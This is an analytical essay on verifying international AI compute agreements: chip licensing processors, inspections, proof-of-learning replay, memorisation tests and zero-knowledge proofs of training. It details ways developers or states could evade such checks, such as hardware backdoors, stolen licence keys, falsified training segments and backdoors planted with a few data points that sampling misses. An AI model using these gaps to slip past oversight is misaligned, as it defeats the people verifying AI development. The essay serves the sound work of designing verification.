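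All these defences are useless if the manufacturer has built in a backdoor. Two states in a treaty would each suspect the other of this, and Petrie and Aarne accept that a state involved in designing the hardware could introduce weaknesses too subtle to rule out confidently.

One proposal is to publish the full design of the guarantee processor, so that a rival's engineers could study every part. The processor is small enough that this would not reveal the AI chip's trade secrets. Inspectors would then pick finished chips at random, take them apart, and compare scans of the circuits with the published design. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and act on the answer of any two that agree.

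Random sampling suits this problem because useful cheating requires so many chips. If 1% of a large stock has been altered, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one altered chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Inspecting a random sample of 300 chips from a stock of a million would very likely catch a scheme that altered 10,000, though the scans might destroy the sampled chips. The sample has to come from the whole stock, and an owner can keep altered chips out of it by reporting them lost. Inspectors must also be able to recognise an alteration. If the manufacturer has put the same hidden weakness into every chip, all 300 will look identical, and comparing them won't reveal it.

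MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, says in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the difficulty of auditing hardware is the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments to monitor AI. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined countermeasures from chip design to fabrication and found none sufficient alone, so they recommend combining several. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a system that avoids much of the problem because it doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Guards and inspectors would make sure that monitoring devices were correctly installed and wired, with seals and signing keys as additional protection. This seems more realistic for the chips already in data centres, but it requires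 people on site, which the design in the *flex HEGs memo* was meant to make unnecessary.

### Evidence has to arrive in time

Ansari argues that chips should meet the same standard as nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites and uses remote surveillance, so that a state that diverts material runs a serious risk of discovery, even though the agency can't make diversion physically impossible. By the same argument, chips can't be perfectly protected against a state, but a state would have to tamper with thousands of them to gain much, and it would be hard to hide so many opened enclosures.

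The argument is sound for detection, even with imperfect seals. Some older nuclear seals could reportedly be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne reasonably doubt that anyone could defeat seals across much of a data centre unnoticed. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that deterred secret violations through impromptu inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

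Detection is useful only if someone can act on it before the run ends. Suppose inspectors visit unannounced at random, once every three months on average, and always notice tampering. The chance that they arrive during a five-month run is about 81%. If the laboratory work, the owner's denials and the decision to intervene take two months after the visit, inspectors have to arrive within the first three months, and the chance drops to 63%. Random visits averaging one a month would raise it to 95%. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example takes 96,000 chips only one month, so a two-month response would come too late however often inspectors visited.

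Continuous monitoring would shorten the first delay, but not the time needed for a decision. Data centres usually have cameras already, and each device could send a frequent signal that its enclosure is intact, with an inspector following up whenever a signal stops. Refusing further licences would stop the owner's other chips as their allowances ran out, but not the freed chips, which no longer need licences. To stop those, somebody would have to cut the power or seize the machines. A national regulator may be able to do that within days, but an international body probably couldn't. The IAEA, for example, works by consent and has no authority to disable a nuclear plant.

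Delay is also more harmful here than the nuclear comparison suggests, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy before anyone arrives. Tamper evidence therefore looks adequate for companies within reach of a court, and for states that intend to stay in an agreement, if monitoring is nearly continuous. When chips are smuggled or a state openly defies the rules, the lock has to hold by itself until someone finds the chips or responds in some other way.

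### When the licence authority fails

A licensing scheme also makes the authority's private key a target. Anyone who stole it could sign unlimited licences, and every chip with the matching public key would accept them. Petrie's blocks have the public key wired in, so the authority couldn't replace it on chips already sold. He suggests using a different key for each batch, so that a stolen key would work only on that batch.

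If every copy of the key were destroyed, all the chips, including those of lawful users, would stop working permanently once they used up their allowances. An attacker who wanted only to cause damage might prefer this, or might just block the delivery of licences until the allowances ran out.

Backing up a key protects against losing it, but each unencrypted copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. Suppose five offices each hold a complete key, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 23%. If each office instead holds a different key and the chips require signatures from any three, a thief has to succeed at three offices, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. The scheme also still works if any two keys are lost. These figures assume that thefts at different offices are independent, which wouldn't be true if all five used the same flawed equipment.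 Petrie recommends this kind of shared control, encrypted backups in different places, and certified hardware for storing the keys.

The update system needs the same care, because whoever can sign firmware can change the rules on every chip. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough parties from a set list have signed it. They also worry that a state that helped build the system might use it to shut down a rival's chips on a signal, or to introduce small errors that spoil the rival's work without any obvious cause, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

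One way to limit the harm to lawful users is a minimum level of service that no authority can revoke. A chip without a licence would run slowly but never stop. Petrie and Aarne find two difficulties with this option. If the minimum is generous, enough unlicensed chips together can still train a large model, and if it is very low, a hospital is hardly better off than with no service at all. Also, no one could repair the permanent part of the firmware without the owner's cooperation, so an attacker who found a flaw there could exploit it for the life of the chip.

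## Can a developer prove how a model was trained by letting someone repeat parts of the run?

A licensing authority can know exactly how many chip-hours it has allowed without knowing what the chips computed. One way to find out is to repeat part of the training run. Training is a sequence of steps, each of which depends only on the state left by the previous step and the next batch of data. If the developer saves that state periodically, someone else can start from any saved state, repeat the next few hundred steps and check whether they reach the next saved state.

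Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) made this into a protocol, mainly for disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the path that led to them, so the real owner can settle the matter by producing the path. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. It also records the settings and the order of the data.
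2. The verifier confirms that the initial weights look random.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one of each pair and trains it for k steps on the recorded data.
4. If the result lies close enough to the later checkpoint, the segment passes.

The full record, called a training transcript, has to contain more than weights and data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking companies that adapt models for clients, also saves the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the repeated steps can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look fine.

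Storing checkpoints is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle. A model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each fills 810 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints take 810 terabytes, plus space for the running averages. Large developers already save checkpoints routinely.

### A small sample, drawn late

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this for everyone would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. A sample is far cheaper, and the arithmetic is the same as for inspecting chips at random. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments between checkpoints, the chance that 45 random segments include at least one false one is:

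1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 90%

The number of segments to repeat hardly depends on how long the run is, so checking gets relatively cheaper as runs grow. Take the earlier run of 10^26 FLOP, which needed 96,000 chip-months, and cut it into 10,000 segments. Repeating 45 of them takes:

96,000 chip-months × 45 ÷ 10,000 = 432 chip-months

A cluster of 5,000 chips could do that in under three days, if it worked as efficiently as the original.

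Sampling is much worse at finding a lie confined to one place. The same 45 checks would hit a single false segment among 10,000 only 0.45% of the time. This may be acceptable for enforcing a limit on compute, because hiding a lot of training inside one segment should leave an implausibly large jump in the weights, and a verifier can check every segment for such jumps without retraining anything. It is less acceptable for detecting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to plant one.

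The developer must also not learn which segments will be checked until its record of the run is fixed. Otherwise it could train honestly on those segments and do what it liked on the rest. In Xia and colleagues' design, the developer commits to every step with a hash and then seals the whole record with a final hash. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor repeats, though the working prototype draws its random numbers locally. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, have the auditor commit to a secret random seed before training and reveal it once the record is frozen. This prevents the developer from preparing for the sample and the auditor from changing it after seeing the record.

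Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random sampling by ranking steps by how sharply the error changed and how far the weights moved, then checking the odd-looking steps more often. In test runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, the odd-looking group contained 9 of the 15 steps where they had secretly changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests. When the ranking flagged none of the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than random sampling.

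Even the good results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers knew which steps were false when they set the number of checks. The developer also supplies the figures used for the ranking and can smooth them. It seems safer to keep most of the sample random and use the ranking only as a supplement.

### Tying the transcript to the chips

Proof-of-training is easier to use in an ownership dispute than in regulation. A thief doesn't know the sequence of training steps that produced the model, and has little reason to spend more than the original training cost on inventing one. A developer hiding a forbidden run knows the real sequence and might be willing to spend twice that cost to conceal the run. The regulator also has to know that the training transcript describes what the chips did.

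Shavit's 2023 scheme gets this link from the chips. At random moments, the firmware briefly interrupts the chip and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and either stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Each piece contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs would practically never produce the same one.

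Inspectors later pick chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them, and the verifier checks the transcript by repeating parts of the run. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The scheme might therefore also expose an undeclared run, provided the inspectors know about the chips it used.

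He also worked out how many chips inspectors would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, with each chip taking one snapshot every ten days on average:

| Size of the forbidden run | Samples a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Samples a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
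| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are far easier to catch because they occupy more chips for longer. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chip samples a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

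These figures depend on every sampled chip having the snapshot firmware, and the guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. The number of samples needed also rises as chips get faster or as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. A more awkward problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware can't easily distinguish this work from training. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this, which leaves a fairly large gap in a scheme meant to cover a whole country.

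### Testing what the developer says about its data

Replaying training takes so much compute that a verifier can check only a few segments this way. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for tests that take less compute and could run on every segment. They call the goal proof-of-training-data, a way to convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

Their main test uses a habit of neural networks. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure it by subtraction:

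memorisation of a text = average error on unseen texts − error on this text

If the developer's record is true, the model's memorisation of each segment's data should jump at the checkpoint right after that segment. Researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, a family of open models with published checkpoints. The jump was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million, which is encouraging for using the test on much larger models. The pattern also held during a second pass over the same data. A made-up checkpoint should lack the jump, and the verifier can check for it by running the model on a small sample of the texts, without any training.

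The test can also put a ceiling on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier finds the size of jump that only the lowest 10% of unseen texts fall below. Among texts the model really trained on, perhaps 1% fall below it. (These numbers are invented.) If the developer secretly left out half of the listed texts, the share below the line would be:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

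Dividing by 10% gives 0.55, so the verifier concludes that the developer skipped at most 55% of the texts. The true figure in this example is 50%.

With these tests, verification can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. The developer has to fix and record the data order and random seeds in advance, but otherwise trains as usual. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. They don't claim to have proved the methods secure, and they accept that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to just a few data points. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add that the approach covers only supervised learning, where the training examples include the right answers, and that models may not always memorise their data temporarily.

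Several research groups showed that a dishonest developer could forge the early proofs-of-learning. Later designs therefore require the developer to derive the initial weights from a known random-number generator and to commit to the settings and the data order before training starts. The developer must also finalize the training record before the verifier samples parts of the run to repeat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery and scaling to large models as unsolved.

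Developers can't commit to the data in advance for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from how well its own attempts turn out, because they can't publish a hash of text the model hasn't written yet. Shavit saw no obvious solution in 2023, and reinforcement learning has become much more important since. If text generation were exactly repeatable, the verifier could reproduce the same attempts from a saved checkpoint, so a commitment to the prompts and the random seed might be enough. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, has taken part in fully reproducible reinforcement-learning training. SGLang's repeatable text generation added about 34% overhead, which is significant because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text.

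### Why the same step gives different numbers

In step 4 of the original procedure, the result only has to be "close enough". The reason is rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding from the left gives:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

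Adding the small numbers first gives:

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial sums. Types of GPU vary in core count and cache size, so they split the work differently. On a single GPU, the order of addition can also depend on which thread finishes first. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so two copies of a run slowly diverge. Srivastava and colleagues saw this on three types of Nvidia GPU, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

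The obvious remedy is to allow a small difference, but this weakens the proof. Suppose a model has a billion weights and harmless rounding changes each of them by 0.00001. The usual measure of distance squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

√(10^9) × 0.00001 ≈ 0.3

A verifier that tolerates a distance of 0.3 would accept a checkpoint in which one weight is off by 0.3 and all the others are correct. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes the general point that reducing so many numbers to a single distance can let several different checkpoints pass. Small deviations can also add up across segments, because the verifier starts each one from the developer's own checkpoint. If the segments can be repeated exactly, the two sides can avoid this problem by comparing hashes.

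### Making the repeat exact

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way to get exactly matching results from different types of GPU. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer. The harmless differences between GPUs are in the last digits, so both machines nearly always round to the same number. Occasionally a value falls almost exactly halfway between two candidates, and one machine rounds up while the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded values near these midpoints, and the auditor copies those decisions where the two machines might round differently.

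This produced identical weights on all three GPU types for GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and for a small image classifier. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. With unoptimised code, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the log was about 20 megabytes per step. Each step covered 8 passages of 64 tokens, so one pass over the 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare used for training takes about 2,150 steps and produces about 43 gigabytes of log.

 

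Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for disputes. The auditor repeats the entire run, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree with a single hash at the top. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time. Twenty comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement among a million checkpoints, and a judge then repeats only the short interval leading up to it. Repeating a frontier run is far too expensive for routine inspections, however, and the experiments didn't cover training spread over many chips.

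Work published in 2026 has moved to larger models, usually by requiring everyone to use the same type of chip and add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s with and without a fixed order. Fixing the order added 1.6% to the time per step on texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192. At those rates, a $100 million training run would cost an extra $1.6 million to $8.2 million.

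Tensor parallelism, in which several chips each compute part of a layer and then add up their results, is harder to make deterministic. Frontier runs commonly use it inside each server. The fast way to do this addition on H100 servers is not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and the deterministic alternatives lose 64% or 89% of the communication bandwidth. Training would slow down much less, since chips can often compute while they communicate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the faster alternative could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, or very little if computation and communication overlap well, but they haven't measured this in a full run. They propose writing special software for this operation, which seems feasible because the layout of the chips and the size of the messages never change.

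Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn took on a harder task by training Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, so that anyone can repeat any step exactly on different hardware, including consumer GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. Every machine adds the numbers in each sum in the same order. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so all the others have to do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, however many chips share the work.

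Training Open-1B took about a month on 48 H100s, at roughly five times the GPU time of ordinary optimised training. That figure excludes hashing the model's state, which the real run did at every step. With hashing included, the reported speeds imply a factor of about 6.7. Judging by its speed and length, the run used about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 22,000 times less than 10^26. No frontier developer would accept a fivefold increase in GPU time, but a regulator wouldn't need to ask for it if the verifier had the same chips as the developer.

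Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a random audit caught a false report of how far the weights had moved, and separate targeted checks caught skipped updates and false reports of the error. The fine-tuning runs were short and changed only a small set of added weights, so they are better evidence for the auditing procedure than for its use on a frontier run.

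### Can a whole fleet stay exact?

Repeating part of a training run exactly, to the last digit, would probably be unworkable if it required keeping 100,000 chips identical for months. A real fleet contains chips of different ages, engineers update the software, and parts fail every day.

Replay requires less than that, because the verifier repeats one segment at a time and needs only to know and match the chips, software and layout the developer used for that segment. Individual chips of the same type seem to be interchangeable. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that two separate H100 machines gave identical results in every test, while an A100 and an H100 never matched. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces the differences to software and the layout of the chips' cores, and rules out manufacturing defects. Both studies only partly support this argument,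 because they concern inference, which involves less communication between chips than training does.

Hardware failures needn't prevent a run from being repeated either. Donaghy and colleagues define the order of the training data independently of the number of chips, so a run that loses a server can resume on a smaller cluster with the same data in the same order. A chip that silently miscalculates is harder to deal with, because an honest segment would then fail the replay. A sensible verifier would investigate a single mismatch and treat several as strong evidence of cheating. This reintroduces some tolerance, but only for a few unexplained segments, not for small errors in all of them.

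### What the verifier gets to see

Ordinary replay reveals nearly everything to the verifier, who needs the training code, the settings, the data for the chosen segments and the checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep this material secret. Srivastava and colleagues accept that a company with a closed model will work only with auditors it trusts with the weights. This arrangement may work between a company and its national regulator, but rival states would be unlikely to agree to it.

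Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer initially hands over only hashes of the transcript. Once the verifier has chosen which segments to repeat, the developer loads the real data and checkpoints into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the segments and reports whether they passed. The same cluster can check whether the developer followed the rules, for example by adding up the training compute, searching the data for code that exploits software vulnerabilities, or testing the finished model on agreed benchmarks. The verifier receives the results of these checks without seeing the model.

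Both sides still have to trust the cluster's chips, so hidden backdoors are a problem again, but on a much smaller scale. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips could check a run that had used 96,000, and the two sides could buy those 5,000 at random, guard them jointly and examine them closely. The cluster would also need the same types of chip as the runs it checks, with new ones added whenever developers upgrade. Shavit expects that keeping such clusters compatible could be quite challenging.

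A developer may refuse to send its weights off-site, even to a neutral cluster. It would then have to run the check on its own machines and convince the verifier of the result. The main candidate for doing this is a zero-knowledge proof.

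## Can cryptography prove it without revealing the model?

In principle it can. A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof in seconds without learning the weights or the data, so the two sides don't have to buy and guard a neutral cluster together. But making the proof can take thousands of times as much computation as the training step.

### Training as a very long list of equations

To prove a computation, the developer's software first turns it into equations called constraints. These use arithmetic in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. A multiplication followed by an addition becomes one small equation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values and must then convince the verifier that they satisfy every equation.

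The verifier doesn't need to go through the equations one at a time. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes 10^12 multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and check that

A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes only about 3 × 10^8 multiplications, and over a large finite field a wrong C almost never passes. Most provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck. It works on committed values, so the verifier needn't see the tables, and a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds of questions and answers. For exponentials and other awkward functions, the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

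The shortcut requires exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so the two sides of the equation would usually differ in their last digits even if C were exactly what the GPU computed. Published provers therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 10,000, for example, 0.1234 becomes 1,234.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then describes a different computation from the one the GPU ran. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot's answer, but over a long training run a fixed-point copy would drift from the original and end with different weights. A developer could avoid the mismatch by training in whole numbers from the start. No frontier developer does so for all of pre-training, and nobody knows yet whether it would reduce accuracy too much.

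*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes much of the computing burden to the size of the numbers and the amount of data. Many provers use 256-bit numbers. A GPU has to combine several smaller multiplications to multiply two of them, and the circuits that make it fast at AI go mostly unused. The developer must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes has to process the model one layer at a time.

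### From ten million parameters to thirteen billion

When Sun, Bai and colleagues published *zkDL* in 2023, they knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training that could handle a million parameters. Their system covers the forward pass, in which the network produces its output, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. It takes tens of seconds for a network of 10 million parameters, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

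Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, links the proofs of successive iterations. Each new proof also confirms the one before it, so the final proof stays the same size however long the run, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give its figures for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. Proving one iteration takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, and checking the proof takes 130 milliseconds. If a run had a million iterations and the developer proved them one after another, this would take:

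10^6 × 882 seconds = 8.82 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 28 years

The developer might not have to wait that long. If it saves the weights from every step of training, it could later divide the work among 1,000 machines and finish in about ten days, provided that linking the proofs took little time. The total computing would be the same, though, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, is about 40,000 times the size of this network.

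VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, handles much bigger models by proving a smaller task, LoRA fine-tuning, in which a developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving one step takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues reran VeriLoRA and measured 327 seconds with 2,048 tokens of text, but Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so this wasn't an independent test. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a fine-tuning step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running it. At 327 seconds a step, one GPU could prove a 1,000-step fine-tuning job in under four days, which many companies could afford.

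Full training is harder to prove because it changes all the weights and takes far longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion. VeriLoRA's ratios are lower but come from a much easier task, and even a ratio of 5,000 would put the cost at $500 billion.

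Faster hardware would probably speed up proving by less than its headline figures. A GPU system called Chimera makes sumcheck almost eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because other steps then take most of the time. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware accelerators and found that only three had reported tests on a neural network, in each case a type used mainly for images. They also made four software changes to an existing prover, some of which helped and some of which hurt, and the proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

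### Committing to everything and proving a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give up on proving every step. In their design, the developer publishes fingerprints of the whole run but proves only the parts that an auditor picks at random. The proofs also follow the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, with no conversion to fixed-point numbers. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step, including the layers, the numerical precision and the order of the data. It then publishes a single hash that fixes the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
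2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, so that it can't change an old one without changing all those after it.
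4. A device on the cables between the servers makes its own hashes of the messages that pass.
5. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals which parts to check. The developer repeats those parts on its GPUs and proves that the numbers match the published hashes and follow from one another as the specification requires. Any result that crossed the network must also match the device's record.
6. Each proof carries a running total of FLOP, and it fails if the total exceeds the limit the developer declared at the start.

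The device in step 4 is necessary because the developer writes all the other records and could otherwise train one model and publish a consistent set of hashes for another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like the auditor to own the device, but would start with network cards that sign their own records. Baker and colleagues also include network taps among the six layers of verification they propose for agreements between states. Neither the auditor's device nor the network cards would see traffic between chips in the same server. Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable belong to which intermediate result, and Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this.

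Equations in whole numbers can describe rounded arithmetic because a floating-point number consists of a sign, some digits and an exponent, each of which can be written as a whole number. For example, if a three-digit decimal version multiplies 3.14 × 10^2 by 2.05 × 10^3, the proof checks that 314 × 205 = 64,370 and that the exponents add up. It also checks the rounding to 644, which is correct because 64,370 is within 50 of 64,400. The designers estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints in the binary version.

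The computation this requires grows quickly. In one typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, each entry is a sum of 16,384 multiplications, so proving a single entry takes about 1.5 million constraints. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the product has 33.6 million entries, and proving them all would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. The auditor therefore picks 4,605 entries at random to check.

### The running FLOP count

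The rule in step 6 can be written as:

total after this step = total after the last step + FLOP for one step ≤ declared limit

The proof calculates the FLOP for one step from the specification and doesn't measure what the chips did, so the design needs other ways to catch a developer whose real run is larger than the declared one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cover the main cases. If the layers are wider than declared, the committed starting weights have the wrong shape and fail the first check. If the model has extra layers, the servers exchange more messages than they should, and the backward pass doesn't match the specification. Extra steps also produce extra messages, as long as every step uses the network.

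Extra data takes a few random checks. A developer that trains on twice the declared amount has to use inputs that aren't in the committed dataset about half the time. The chance that seven checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1/2)^7 ≈ 99%

Hiding 10% more data is harder to catch, requiring 49 checks for the same confidence. The designers estimate that the proofs needed to enforce a compute limit would cost only about $15,000 to $25,000 per run. Enforcing such a limit seems to be the best use of the scheme, because a run that greatly exceeds its limit must differ from the declared run in many places.

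### What 4,605 checks can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that 4,605 random checks would almost certainly catch errors in 1% of the entries of an intermediate result. The arithmetic is right. The chance that every check misses is:

0.99^4,605 ≈ 8 × 10^-21

This is about 10^-20, as they claim, but it depends heavily on the 1%. For the matrix product with 33.6 million entries, the figures are:

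| Share of entries that are wrong | Number of wrong entries | Chance that 4,605 checks all miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | About 10^-20 |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3,360 | 63% |
| A single entry | 1 | 99.99% |

With ten times as many checks, the chance of missing errors in 0.1% of the entries would also be about 10^-20. But the computation needed for the proof rises almost in proportion to the number of checks, and no practical number would reliably find a single wrong entry.

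The tiny probability also assumes that the auditor checks a falsified step. If the developer falsified 1% of the steps and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 × 10^-5. This is still very small, but far larger than 10^-20. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call their sampling "detection-grade". It is good evidence against widespread cheating, but like replay it could easily miss a backdoor planted with a few examples.

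The developer also has to be able to repeat whichever step the auditor picks, or the check fails. Keeping Llama's weights from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. A developer could save fewer copies and recompute the steps in between, or the auditor could pick steps at intervals during training, before the developer deletes the old weights.

### Design figures and measured figures

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their scheme to add a total of 2 to 10% overhead to training, mostly from making the run exactly repeatable. They measured the overhead of repeatability on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their prototype for hashing the intermediate results added 1.6 to 3.3%, which they hope better software will reduce to 0.5 to 1.5%. Xia and colleagues mention a similar system for fine-tuning that commits to intermediate results and later repeats a sample in trusted hardware. It slowed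 training by 11 to 36%. That system also stores the results, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 0.5 to 1.5% could be optimistic.

The proving costs are calculations that assume 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, though the true number could be from 50 to 150. They also assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints a second, which the designers concede may be too fast. On those assumptions, a proof covering all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B takes 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, which would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000. A whole audit, with 10,000 small checks and 610 larger ones, would cost about $326,000, or a third of one per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

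The designers call the seven-hour proof a "full-step" challenge, but the calculation covers only 2,048 tokens, whereas one step of a frontier run processes millions. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so the computation behind this proof is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11 weights) × 2,048 tokens ≈ 5 × 10^15 FLOP

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one H100 could repeat this computation in about 12 seconds. The proof takes 2.6 × 10^7 GPU-seconds, roughly two million times as long. The scheme is cheap only because it proves so little of the run. Auditors could accept that slowdown if they only wanted to check random slices, but proving a complete update to the weights would probably cost far more than $14,000, since the update combines the results from all the slices. Where the two sides can agree on a neutral cluster, replay is a much better option.

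### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. One is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method that calculates the backward pass. They call this proof their highest-risk milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible. In one passage they write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more.

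zkDL proved backpropagation for a network of about ten million parameters in 2023, and Kaizen did so the following year. VeriLoRA proves a backward pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, but only to update a small set of extra weights. The problem that still seems open is proving backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's native floating-point arithmetic. zkDL and VeriLoRA, and apparently Kaizen too, use fixed-point numbers. Researchers have a plausible method for proving floating-point arithmetic but haven't combined it with backpropagation at this scale.

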